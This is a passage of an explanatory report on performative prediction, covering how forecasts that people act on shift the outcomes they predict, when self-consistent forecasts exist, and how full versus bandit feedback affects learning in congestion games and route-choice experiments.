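# Distribution shift caused by predictions that people act on, and whether it falls as decisions repeat

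## How can showing a prediction change the outcome it predicts?

A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts because drivers can see it and change their routes. Suppose an app expects heavy traffic on one of two roads into a city and shows this forecast to every driver at once. Many drivers who had planned to take that road switch to the other one, and the road that was expected to be busy ends up half empty. The forecast was wrong because drivers responded to it, though it may have been a good estimate of what they would have done otherwise.

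*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in traffic leaving a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, so a small country road is forecast to be fastest. Much of the crowd takes it, and it jams. A forecast is self-defeating when, as here, it moves the outcome away from what it predicted.

Other forecasts are self-fulfilling because people's reactions move the outcome towards the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a video platform in *Performative Prediction*. A model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that hospitals have both kinds of forecast. When a model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge,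 staff arrange extra care and the patient stays well at home, so the prediction looks wrong in the model's record. When a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, so the prediction looks accurate.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton's definition is stricter than the everyday one because the belief must be false at the start and the behaviour it provokes must make it true. Merton also explained that such errors last because the prophet can point to the ruined bank as proof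 of having been right all along. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that accounts for its own effect.

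Machine learning took up the question much later. Its term for predictions that change what they predict, "performative", comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). The word is borrowed from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" counts as an action because it makes the promise. In the paper's first example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues wrote the distribution of the data as a function of the model in use, whereas ordinary theory treats it as fixed.

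Engineers already had a broader term, distribution shift, for any change between the data used to build a model and the data it later handles. Much of this change has nothing to do with the model. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, where a hospital's patients get older and the old statistics no longer fit them. That would happen even if nobody saw the model's predictions, whereas shift caused by people acting on predictions would stop if they no longer saw them. Both can happen at once, and a fall in accuracy does not by itself reveal the cause.

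*Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (Zhang, Hartline and Hullman, 2023) uses "distribution shift" in a narrower sense, which this report follows from here on. A displayed prediction, or display, is a forecast that people see before they decide. The shift is the gap between the distribution of outcomes on the display and the distribution that results once people have acted on it. In Merton's bank run, depositors' behaviour changed completely, which an engineer would call a large shift, but there was no shift in the narrower sense because the outcome matched the rumour.

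### A simple model of the reaction

One line of algebra is enough to show how the gap arises:

outcome = s + r(display − s)

Here s is the self-consistent forecast, the value that comes true when people see it and act on it. The response coefficient r is how far the outcome moves when the displayed number moves by one unit. It is negative for a self-defeating prediction and positive for a self-fulfilling one. Subtracting the outcome from the display gives the shift, for any r up to 1:

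shift = (1 − r) × |display − s|

Suppose drivers choose between two roads, A and B, and s is 50%. If the app predicts that half the drivers will take road A, half do. One morning the app predicts 70%, which is 20 points above s.

| Response coefficient r | What drivers do | Share on road A | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | avoid the road that looks crowded | 34% | 36 points |
| 0 | ignore the display | 50% | 20 points |
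| +0.8 | follow the crowd | 66% | 4 points |

With r = −0.8, the 20 extra points on the display lower the outcome by 16 points, from 50% to 34%, so the display is off by 36 points. With r = +0.8, meaning drivers follow the crowd, the outcome rises by 16 points to 66%, and the display is off by only 4. Drivers react equally strongly in both cases, but the shift, measured as the gap between display and outcome, is nine times as large in the first. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a forecast has.

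The coefficient r combines how many people see the display, how many of them act on it and what they do. Two traffic models suggest that the number of users matters a good deal. In *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021), drivers choose routes using outdated travel times. If they all pick the route that looks fastest, it may no longer be fastest by the time they are on it, and traffic can swing back and forth between routes. This congestion does not develop when only a fraction of drivers has the information. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models a mix of drivers who follow an app and drivers who keep to fixed preferences. Depending on how widely drivers use the app, part of the traffic can fail to get through and pile up at the starting point. These are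 mathematical models, so they show what could happen but not how large r is on any real road.

The straight line is a simplification. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the outcome as a general function of the prediction, which may not be linear. For example, drivers might ignore a forecast of 55% but stay away if it were 90%. The line is best treated as an approximation for displayed forecasts not too far from s.

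### What happens if the display never changes

If the app shows 70% every morning, drivers notice that road A is never that busy and pay less attention to the screen. If r starts at −0.8 and halves each day, to −0.4, −0.2 and then −0.1, the share of drivers on road A rises from 34% to 42%, 46% and 48%. The shift falls from 36 points to 28, 24 and 22.

The shift will never fall below 20 points, because once drivers ignore the screen altogether, r is 0 and half of them take road A while the screen still shows 70%. Ignoring the forecast removes the error that drivers added by reacting to it, but not the error already in the forecast. If drivers had started out following the crowd, at r = +0.8, the forecast would look worse as they lost interest, because the shift would grow from 4 points to 20. A constant forecast of 70% would come true only if r reached 1. Drivers would then fill road A to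 whatever level the app showed, which they have little reason to do on a congested road.

People can learn to correct for the shift without the shift getting smaller. A driver who has learned that the app reads 20 points too high can subtract 20 and expect the right amount of traffic, even though the display is still 20 points too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure people's expectations separately, using an "anticipation error", which is the distance between a player's guess about the other players and the outcome used to score that player.

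The 20-point floor also depends on the assumption that s stays at 50% while r changes. This means that drivers who ignore the app split evenly between the roads, so the app's 70% was a bad estimate of what drivers would do without it. Many displayed predictions are better estimates, because forecasters build them from data on people who had no display.

A coin-flip example by Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. For one type of coin, the forecast chance of heads is ½ + θ and the actual chance is ½ + μ + εθ. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, so ε plays the same role as r. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.3. Without a forecast, the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model fitted to those flips will forecast 60%, so θ is 0.1. Publishing that forecast raises the actual chance to 63%, a shift of 3 points. If the forecast then stopped affecting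 the coin, the chance would return to 60%. The self-consistent forecast also depends on ε. It is about 64.3% when ε is 0.3 and 60% when ε is 0.

Zhang and colleagues' taxi game is more like the coin example than the two-roads example. Players act as taxi drivers choosing among three Chicago districts, and a display shows where real drivers, who had no such display, would probably have gone. If every player ignored the display and behaved like those drivers, the gap between the prediction and the players' choices would nearly close.

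### People can learn, or the model can change

The shift equals 1 − r multiplied by |display − s|, so it can fall when either factor shrinks. People change r by learning to react differently. The forecaster changes the display, usually by retraining the model on outcomes that its earlier predictions influenced. Moving the display from 70% to 60% halves the shift whatever r is, from 36 points to 18 if drivers avoid the crowd and from 20 to 10 if they ignore the app.

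However, updating the display does not necessarily move it closer to s. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, model drivers who follow live routing. Each time congestion changes, drivers switch to another highway, which then fills up, and traffic can keep oscillating.

When the gap shrinks from month to month, the trend alone doesn't show whether the users learned or the model changed. If the users learned, newcomers may bring the old gap back. If the model changed, newcomers get the better display from their first day, though their reactions may differ from those the model was fitted to. The taxi game avoids this confusion because the researchers never retrained the model during the game's 15 rounds. But each round used a different historical weekday, so the displayed numbers varied. A trend in the shift could therefore reflect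 what players learned or which days came late in the sequence.

### What people see after they decide

How people learn depends partly on what they find out after they act. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives the standard definitions of two kinds of feedback. With full feedback, a learner sees after each round the payoff that every action would have had. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the payoff of the action taken, so getting direct evidence about an action requires trying it. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them finds out only what the chosen machine pays.

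Take the morning on which the app showed 70% on road A and only 34% of drivers went there. A driver who avoided road A might get this screen under bandit feedback:

> You took road B. Your trip took 40 minutes.

Full feedback would add the rest:

> You took road B, and your trip took 40 minutes. Road A took 25 minutes. The forecast share of drivers on road A was 70%, and the actual share was 34%.

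The driver cannot tell from the bandit screen whether road A would have been quicker or whether the forecast was accurate. After a 40-minute trip, the driver might even think road A would have been slower.

The full-feedback screen shows the travel times on both roads and the forecast's error, but the textbook definition of full feedback covers only the travel times. Zhang and colleagues made the forecast's error central to their version. In their bandit condition, players saw whether they had picked up a passenger and how much they had earned so far. In the full condition, players also saw three pictures side by side: the display they had used, the outcome that determined their score, and their own guess about where the other drivers would go. Blue labels marked overestimates and red labels underestimates. From here on, "full feedback" includes the display's error as well as the results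 of all the options.

### Measuring the shift across several options

With two roads, one percentage describes the whole distribution, so the shift is the difference between two percentages. With three districts, there are three differences to combine, and it may matter whether misplaced drivers ended up in a neighboring district or across town. Zhang and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels.

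Imagine 100 taxis and three districts in a row, West, North and East, each one kilometre from the next. The display is the same on both days.

| | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Monday's outcome | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Tuesday's outcome | 60 | 10 | 30 |

To turn the display into Monday's outcome, 5 taxis have to move one kilometre from North to West, and 15 have to move two kilometres from East to West. The total is 5 + 30 = 35 taxi-kilometres, or 0.35 kilometres per taxi across all 100 taxis. On Tuesday all 20 extra taxis in West come from North, so the total is 20 taxi-kilometres, or 0.20 per taxi. West has 20 more taxis than the display showed on both days, but Monday's shift is larger because 15 of them have to move two kilometres instead of one. For two roads set one unit apart, the measure is the share of drivers who would have to switch roads, so a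 display of 70% and an outcome of 34% give 0.36.

In the taxi game, Zhang and colleagues place the districts on a two-dimensional grid and divide the total work by the number of drivers. Their figures are therefore average distances on that grid, not percentage points. They also point out that the measure does not show which districts gained or lost drivers, so they examine the flows to each district separately.

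Perdomo and colleagues use the same distance, which they call Wasserstein-1, to generalise the response coefficient to whole models. They call a setting ε-sensitive if moving the model's parameters by one unit moves the distribution of the data by at most ε. This bound limits the size of the reaction but not its direction, so ε can be the same whether drivers avoid the crowded road or switch to it.

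## Can a forecast that people act on ever be right?

Morgenstern thought that publishing an economic forecast would spoil it. In response, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which stay with the forecaster and cannot affect events, from public ones, which can because they reach the people whose behaviour they concern. In their example, a published forecast influences suppliers' expectations, which in turn influence the price of a commodity. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls that year. Voters may join the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the one behind (an underdog effect), and either reaction can make the poll wrong.

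All three scholars concluded that at least one forecast will come true even after it is published, as long as people's reactions contain no sudden jumps and the outcome has upper and lower limits. They thought social prediction is hard mainly because accurate private forecasts are hard to make, and that publishing a forecast adds no further obstacle in principle.

### Why the curve must cross the diagonal

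Take the two roads again and draw a graph. The horizontal axis is the share of drivers that the app shows for road A, and the vertical axis is the share that actually takes it. The forecast is right wherever the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two shares are equal. Suppose drivers avoid crowds and react like this:

| Display | Outcome | Outcome minus display |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | +85 |
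| 25% | 65% | +40 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 30% | −45 |
| 100% | 10% | −90 |

The share of drivers on a road can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal when the display is 0% and ends on or below it when the display is 100%. If the curve is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the display never makes the outcome jump, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as a pencil puzzle. Nobody can draw a line from the left edge of the square to the right edge without touching the diagonal, lifting the pencil or leaving the square. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several numbers at once, such as the shares of taxis in three districts.

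The limits on the outcome matter as much as the continuity. If a price always ended up one dollar above the published forecast, it would change smoothly with the forecast but never match it. That could happen only if prices had no upper limit.

The argument works whether people avoid crowds or follow them, and however strongly they react. The curve slopes downwards and meets the diagonal once if people avoid crowds, but slopes upwards and may meet it several times if they follow them. For example, if a bank's customers are told that nobody will withdraw their savings, or that everybody will, either forecast could come true.

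### What the forecaster has to know

A correct forecast can exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response curve, including how much suppliers believe the forecast. If their belief changes, the curve changes, and so does the forecast that would come true, as in Perdomo and colleagues' coin example.

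In Palacio-Vera's model, whether this knowledge matters depends on the mix of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With a significant share of hermits, the group has a stable resting point that does not depend on what people expect. A forecaster who can work out that point privately can publish it and still be right, even without knowing how many people will believe it. The two-roads example behaves this way, because a display of 50% comes true at every value of r. With trackers alone, expectations determine where the group ends up, so a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if the forecaster could not have made a correct private one. The main obstacle is then getting people to believe the forecast. Drivers choosing a road act mostly as hermits,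 while depositors in a bank run act as trackers, so the traffic forecaster has the easier job here.

### When behaviour jumps

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the 1954 proofs have withstood several challenges to their logic and mathematics, but critics such as Henshel (1995) doubt that real social reactions are continuous and conclude that the result rarely applies.

Schools provide a plausible example of a jump. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose a student has a 55% chance of graduating without help and a 70% chance with it, and counsellors help everyone whose forecast is below 60%. Any forecast below 60% gets the student help and raises the chance to 70%, while any forecast of 60% or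 more leaves it at 55%, so no forecast can be correct. On the graph, the curve drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

Even a small jump in the outcome can make every forecast wrong. In Perdomo's example, the outcome is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50% and one point below it for higher forecasts, so every forecast is off by exactly one point.

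Perdomo avoids the problem of the jump by choosing the forecast at random. In the school example, the software could display 59.9% for about a third of these students, chosen at random, and 60% for the rest. Counsellors would help only the first group, of whom 70% would graduate, compared with 55% of the others. About 60% of all these students would graduate, which matches the average display. But the display would be about 10 points too low for the students who got help and 5 points too high for those who did not, and the school would be choosing whom to help at random. Perdomo's standard of accuracy allows these errors. A randomised forecast can pass every statistical check that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, although a check of only the students shown exactly 60% would reveal the error.

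Perdomo also gives a method for finding such forecasts, which the 1954 papers did not. It uses algorithms designed to stay accurate on average against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Such an algorithm can also stay accurate when people merely react to the forecast. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds, keeps the n forecasting rules it produced, and then picks one of them at random for each new case. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so running four times as many rounds halves it. The method does not require continuity, but people must keep reacting to a given forecast in the same way. If they learn from experience, like the drivers who stopped paying attention to the app, the guarantee no longer holds.

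Economists have found other cases in which no correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of trade under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version. The two positions are compatible, since Grunberg's claim about most predictions allows for exceptions like Jordan's.

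Another reply to Henshel is that jumps by individuals do not have to add up to a jump by the crowd. Each driver either takes road A or does not, so each driver's decision flips at some point. If a thousand drivers all have different tipping points, a small change in the displayed forecast flips only a few of them, and the share taking road A changes in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. Some forecast will then be right to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But if all thousand drivers have the same tipping point, they all switch at once.

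### Forecasts for shared facilities

Geiger, Besserve and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory*, study an assistant that forecasts how busy a road, a cafeteria or some other shared facility will be. In their model, every user reads the forecast and makes a best response, which is the choice that pays most if the forecast is true. They compare the result with a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. (Their version, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, allows users to have private information.)

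If the forecast comes true, the users' choices provably form an equilibrium. Each user picked the best option given the forecast, and the forecast was correct, so each user picked the best option given what everyone actually did. Users need much less knowledge to reach this equilibrium than game theory normally requires, because the assistant predicts what everyone else will do. The proof assumes that users can judge their options from the forecast outcome alone, and that they know no more about each other than the public information reveals.

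Conversely, a forecaster who knows an equilibrium can bring it about by publishing it, provided that each person has only one best choice in that equilibrium. If some people are indifferent between two options, they may choose the one that makes the forecast wrong.

A forecast can also fail when users are too much alike. In an example by Geiger and colleagues, two people choose between two slots, such as an early and a late lunch, and each wants to avoid the other. The assistant predicts that both will come early, so both come late. The next day it uses that result as its new forecast, so both come early, and they collide every day. Fitting a forecast to the historical frequencies does not help either. The record accurately shows both people early on half the days and both late on the other half, but it is a poor guide to what a better forecast could achieve.

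A forecast that put the first person early and the second late would come true, since each would see the other in a different slot. But it works only because it identifies who will take each slot. If the assistant announced only the totals, one person in each slot, two identical people would have the same information and might well respond by choosing the same slot, which would make the forecast wrong.

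An assistant for a large cafeteria usually cannot name people, and privacy rules may prevent it from seeing what each of them does. It can forecast only the share of users in each slot. Geiger and colleagues prove that a self-consistent forecast of this kind exists when the population is very large and its members' preferences are varied enough. The forecast is a probability distribution over possible shares, because the mix of users varies from day to day. (They also designed an algorithm that updates the forecast and tried it in a campus cafeteria.)

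The simplest version of their model shows how variety helps. A user's preference for slot 1 over slot 0 is the sum of a personal taste, a fixed constant and φ times the share of users that the forecast puts in slot 1. The number φ is negative if people dislike crowds. When tastes are spread evenly over a range of width w, the response coefficient from the two-roads model is:

r = φ / w

If φ is −0.4 and w is 0.5, then r is −0.8. If the same people had more similar tastes, with w at 0.1, r would be −4, and a display one point away from s would miss by 5 points instead of 1.8. A self-consistent forecast exists in both cases, but the more alike people are, the closer the forecaster has to get to it to keep the miss small. If w shrinks to zero, the curve becomes a jump and a self-consistent forecast may not exist.

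### Do people simply best-respond?

Geiger and colleagues concede that the best-response assumption is sometimes too strong, and they treat it as a first step. Kayongo, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Visualization Equilibrium*, ran an experiment that puts it to the test. They recruited 606 people on Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk and kept the 400 who passed attention checks. Participants chose between two locations, such as two beaches, in a congestion game, where an option pays less the more people choose it. If a is the share of players at location A, the payoffs in points are:

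- location A: 40 − 30a
- location B: 20 + 60a

Both locations pay 33.3 points when 22% of players choose A, so this is the Nash equilibrium. The average payoff is highest at 44%.

Each participant made 20 choices and never learned the results. Eighteen of the choices came with a chart of where 30 earlier players had supposedly gone, with the share at A ranging from 10% to 50% in steps of five percentage points. Half of the charts were private. Participants knew that nobody else would see these charts and that they were representative of the players who would determine their payoff, so the correct response was to pick the location that the chart showed to be better. The other charts were public, so participants had to consider how everyone else would react to them. Some participants saw ordinary bar charts, and others saw animated bars that cycled through possible samples to make the uncertainty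 harder to ignore.

When the public chart was close to the 22% equilibrium, about half of the participants chose A, so displaying the equilibrium would not have brought it about.

This failure is consistent with best-responding, though. At 22% both locations pay the same, so either choice is a best response, and people who flip a coin will split evenly. Geiger and colleagues' theorem excludes this kind of tie. The private charts are a better test of best-responding, because most of them had one right answer. Depending on the chart, 25% to 40% of participants chose the location it showed to be worse. Kayongo and colleagues suggest that some were gambling on a lucky result, and that others may have thought the payoff table meant every split was equally likely.

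Making the chart public changed behaviour further, reducing the odds of choosing the location that looked better by about a third. When participants described their strategy for public bar charts, 42% said they reacted directly to the chart and 32% said they thought about how others would react to it. Another 15% said they went by the payoffs regardless of the chart, and 9% said they chose at random. One participant worked out that B would stop paying well if everyone chose it, but "chose B anyway".

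Kayongo and colleagues also looked for the display that would match the behaviour it produced, which they call a visualization equilibrium. They fitted a straight line to the share of participants who chose A at each displayed share, and calculated where the two shares would be equal. This was at 34% for bar charts (95% interval 32% to 36%) and 35% for the animated version (33% to 37%). Both values lie well inside the range of shares that participants saw, so estimating them did not require extending the line beyond the data. The estimates depend on the payoffs and the population, so another game could give a very different number.

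Mistakes and differences between people probably helped to create this crossing. If everyone had chosen the better-looking location, all players would have gone to A whenever the chart showed less than 22% there, and to B whenever it showed more. The curve would have dropped from 100% to 0% at that point, and a forecast could have been correct only if it showed exactly 22% and 22% of players then chose A. Real participants disagreed and made errors, so the share at A changed more gradually.

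But a forecast of 34% is not an equilibrium in Geiger and colleagues' sense. With 34% of players at A, a player at A earns 29.8 points and a player at B earns 40.4. Anyone who believed the forecast and worked out the payoffs would choose B, so it comes true only because enough people choose A anyway. The average payoff is still higher than at 22%. Participants could not learn from experience that B was better, because they never saw the outcome of a choice. If experience taught more of them to choose B when a chart showed 34% at A, the share at A would fall below 34% and the forecast would be too high.

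## Why does it matter whether people see every outcome or only their own?

Seeing just their own results would have helped the participants in Kayongo and colleagues' study only a little. A player at location A who saw a score of 29.8 points would have had nothing to compare it with unless they also saw the 40.4 points at location B, which would have given them a clear reason to move.

### What a single result can teach

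Under bandit feedback, where drivers see only their own outcomes, a bad result could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the driver was unlucky. Suppose a display shows a 60% chance of finding a passenger in North, but so many drivers go there that the real chance is 40%. A driver who tries North once and finds nobody has learned little, since that would happen 40% of the time even if the display were right. If the driver goes there 15 times and trusts the display only if more than half of the trips succeed, the driver will still reach the wrong conclusion about one time in five. The driver would need about 65 trips to reduce that risk to one in twenty.

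With full feedback, a driver learns that day's error at once. If the display showed 30 of 100 taxis in North and 45 went, the driver can see that it was 15 too low. It takes longer to learn whether the display is usually too low, because traffic varies from day to day, but each report adds evidence, even on days when the driver went somewhere else.

Noussair and Qiao (2025), in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*, describe a laboratory game in which six players choose between two routes. Each player's payoff is a random amount minus a penalty for congestion. On the route with more capacity, a payoff between 5 and 10 points is possible whether none or all of the other five players took it, so a player who sees only that payoff cannot tell whether the route was congested.

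Under bandit feedback, a driver can learn about road A only by exploring, which means taking the road and risking a slower trip. If the driver's first trip on road A is unusually bad, the driver may never go back and learn that it was an exception. An unusually good first trip does less harm, because the driver returns and soon learns what the road is normally like. In a congestion game, exploring also affects other drivers, since each driver who tries road A adds to its traffic.

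### How much slower is learning?

Online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies repeated decisions, measures a learner's losses as regret. Regret is the total payoff of the best single option in hindsight minus the learner's total. Suppose a taxi driver picked up 7 passengers in 15 rounds, and the best single option was going to North every time, which would have brought 10. The driver's regret is 3.

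The standard guarantees for good learning algorithms grow at these rates:

- full feedback: about √(T log K)
- bandit feedback: about √(TK)

T is the number of rounds, K is the number of options and log is the natural logarithm. Each payoff lies between 0 and 1, and the rates leave out constant factors. With 15 rounds and three options, as in the taxi game, they work out as follows:

| Feedback | Calculation | Total regret | Regret per round |
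|---|---|---|---|
| Full | √(15 × 1.10) | 4.1 | 0.27 |
| Bandit | √(15 × 3) | 6.7 | 0.45 |

By these formulas, reducing regret to 0.1 per round with three options takes about 110 rounds with full feedback and 300 with bandit feedback. The gap widens with more options. With 100 options, regret after the same number of rounds is almost five times as high with bandit feedback as with full feedback.

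An algorithm called Hedge shows where the logarithm comes from. Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, describe how it works. The learner starts with a probability for each option. After each round, it multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller the worse that option did, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The learning rate, η, sets how strongly the latest results count. For a learner that starts with equal probabilities and keeps η constant, the textbook bound is:

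regret ≤ (log K)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large when η is small, because the learner is slow to abandon bad options, and the second is large when η is large, because the learner overreacts to chance results. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 log K / T), where it equals √(T log K / 2), or about 2.9 in the taxi case.

Hedge needs the result of every option in every round. With bandit feedback, an algorithm has to estimate the missing results, usually by giving extra weight to results from options it rarely chooses. These estimates are right on average, but their noise grows with the number of options, K, which is why K appears in the bandit rate without a logarithm.

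Both guarantees hold for any sequence of payoffs, even one that an opponent designs to make learning hard. They apply to one learner using a good algorithm, and can't be used to predict how far a crowd's behaviour will be from a displayed forecast. Drivers who ignore the constant 70% forecast and split evenly between two equally fast roads have no regret, but the shift is still 20 percentage points. Conversely, Kayongo and colleagues' display of 34% would match the outcome, so there would be no shift, but anyone who kept choosing location A would miss out on 10.6 points per round.

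### When everyone gets the same report

Full feedback can also cause trouble, because everyone learns at the same time which option did better. Suppose that one morning 34 of 100 drivers take road A and need 25 minutes, while the other 66 take road B and need 40. Assume the roads are identical and each extra car adds the same delay, so an even split would give everyone a 32.5-minute trip. That evening, the drivers on road B learn from a full report that road A was 15 minutes faster. Only 16 of them need to switch to even out the traffic. If half of them switch, road A gets 67 cars and becomes the slower road, and half of its drivers switch back after the next report.

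The table shows how many cars are on road A if half of the drivers on the slower road switch each day, and if only one in ten switches.

| Day | Half switch | One in ten switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 67 | 41 |
| 3 | 34 | 47 |
| 4 | 67 | 52 |
| 5 | 33 | 47 |

Traffic keeps swinging between about 33 and 67 cars when half the drivers switch, but the swing shrinks to between 47 and 53 when one in ten does. If the app showed 50% every day and the drivers kept reacting only to the reports, the shift would stay at about 17 points with half of them switching, but would fall to about 3 points with one in ten switching.

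Bandit feedback may slow the switching, because a driver who knows only that road B took 40 minutes may blame bad luck. It could also speed up the switching if drivers assume the other road was faster.

In both columns, road A carries about 50 cars on average once the pattern has settled, so the average can be close to equilibrium even when daily errors are large. Krichene and colleagues model a very large population of drivers who get full feedback and whose average regret shrinks towards zero. They prove that traffic averaged over time approaches equilibrium, but traffic on individual days may not settle. It does settle if drivers use Hedge and gradually lower their learning rate in a suitable way, so that each new report changes their behaviour less than the one before.

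The swing between 33 and 67 cars violates the assumption that regret shrinks. A driver who stayed on either road would average 32.5 minutes, while the average trip takes about 35 minutes because most drivers are on the crowded road each time. People who noticed this would have a reason to stop switching. Krichene and colleagues assume throughout that people see every outcome (full feedback), so their proofs do not show whether results would be better or worse if people saw only their own (bandit feedback).

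Other models do produce lasting swings. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007) reviews a game in which an odd number of players choose between two options and those in the minority win. In a learning model popular among physicists, each player has a few rules for choosing an option based on recent results, and tends to use the rule with the best record. Players also keep score for the rules they did not use, which requires knowing how the other option would have done. The average split is even, but the numbers keep fluctuating from round to round. If there are many players and few distinct rules, large groups follow the same rule and the swings become much bigger than if players chose at random. Making players less sensitive to the scores reduces these swings.

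The result depends heavily on how people learn. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (Kets and Voorneveld, 2007) applies several well-known learning rules to the minority game and finds that their predictions differ considerably. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real crowds overshoot.

### Two hundred rounds on two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran 12 sessions with 18 people each, mostly law and economics students in Bonn. Participants chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The travel times were:

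- main road: 6 + 2 × the number of drivers on it
- side road: 12 + 3 × the number of drivers on it

Each player earned 40 points minus the travel time. In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, so both trips take 30 units of time and everyone earns 10 points.

After each round, participants in six sessions saw only the travel time on their own road, which is bandit feedback. Participants in the other six also saw the travel time on the other road. Economists use the term "forgone payoff" for what someone would have earned from an option they didn't choose. The average payoffs in this table come from an earlier version of the study, *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* (Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2003).

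| | Own road only | Both roads |
|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Road changes per round | 4.82 | 4.27 |
| Average payoff per round | 9.11 | 9.24 |

Average use was almost exactly at equilibrium with either kind of feedback, but the number of people on each road fluctuated until the end of every session. If 18 people chose independently at random, each with a 68% chance of taking the main road, the standard deviation of the number on that road would be 1.98. The fluctuations in the experiment were only 10% smaller than this when one road was reported and 16% smaller when both were.

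Traffic fluctuated slightly less when participants saw both roads. The difference was statistically significant, but one of the sessions with both roads reported fluctuated more than any other session in the experiment. Selten and colleagues think participants who saw only their own road changed more often because they had to visit the other road to find out about conditions there. Road changes became less frequent over time in all six sessions with both roads reported. With one road reported, they rose in two sessions, fell in two and showed no clear trend in two. In every session, people who changed roads more often earned less.

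Participants reacted differently to a slow trip. Selten and colleagues classed 44% as direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad result. Another 14% were contrary responders, who tended to stay because they expected others to leave. The remaining 42% fitted neither description clearly. When the two groups move in opposite directions, their choices partly cancel out, which limits any overshoot. In *Contrarians do better*, a later route-choice experiment with full and partial information about past travel times, contrary responders performed better. Traffic reached equilibrium several times but did not stay there.

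Reporting both travel times can also make switching look more attractive than it is, because the reported times leave out the delay that a switching driver would add. At equilibrium both roads take 30 units, but a driver who moves from the main road to the side road becomes its seventh user and needs 33. According to Kets, players in the minority-game model who account for their own effect settle into an equilibrium.

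Nobody in Selten and colleagues' experiment saw a forecast, so it tests feedback and provides no direct evidence about displayed predictions. It does suggest how hard accurate prediction would be. If a display had forecast six drivers on the side road in every round, and this was correct on average and changed nobody's behaviour, the actual share on that road would still have varied around the forecast with a standard deviation of 9 or 10 percentage points.

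### Full information can hurt at first and help later

Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether more information helps. Kets notes that more information sometimes lowered average payoffs in games where players decide whether to enter a market. In another market-entry experiment, players who saw others' choices eventually settled into an equilibrium. In 2007 Kets still considered the effect of information an open puzzle.

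Noussair and Qiao's newer experiment suggests that timing is part of the answer. It uses smaller groups than Selten and colleagues' study, different costs, and payoffs with a random component, so it is not a replication. Forty-eight groups of six people took part, with 36 groups in China and 12 in the United States. Each group played 40 rounds under each of three conditions, in varying order. The conditions differed in whether nobody, half of the group or everyone got information about congestion on both routes after each round.

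The cost of using route a equals the number of drivers on it, and the cost of route b is twice the number of drivers on it. With four drivers on route a and two on route b, everyone pays 4 points, which is both the equilibrium and the lowest possible average. If n drivers take route a, the average cost is:

4 + ½(n − 4)²

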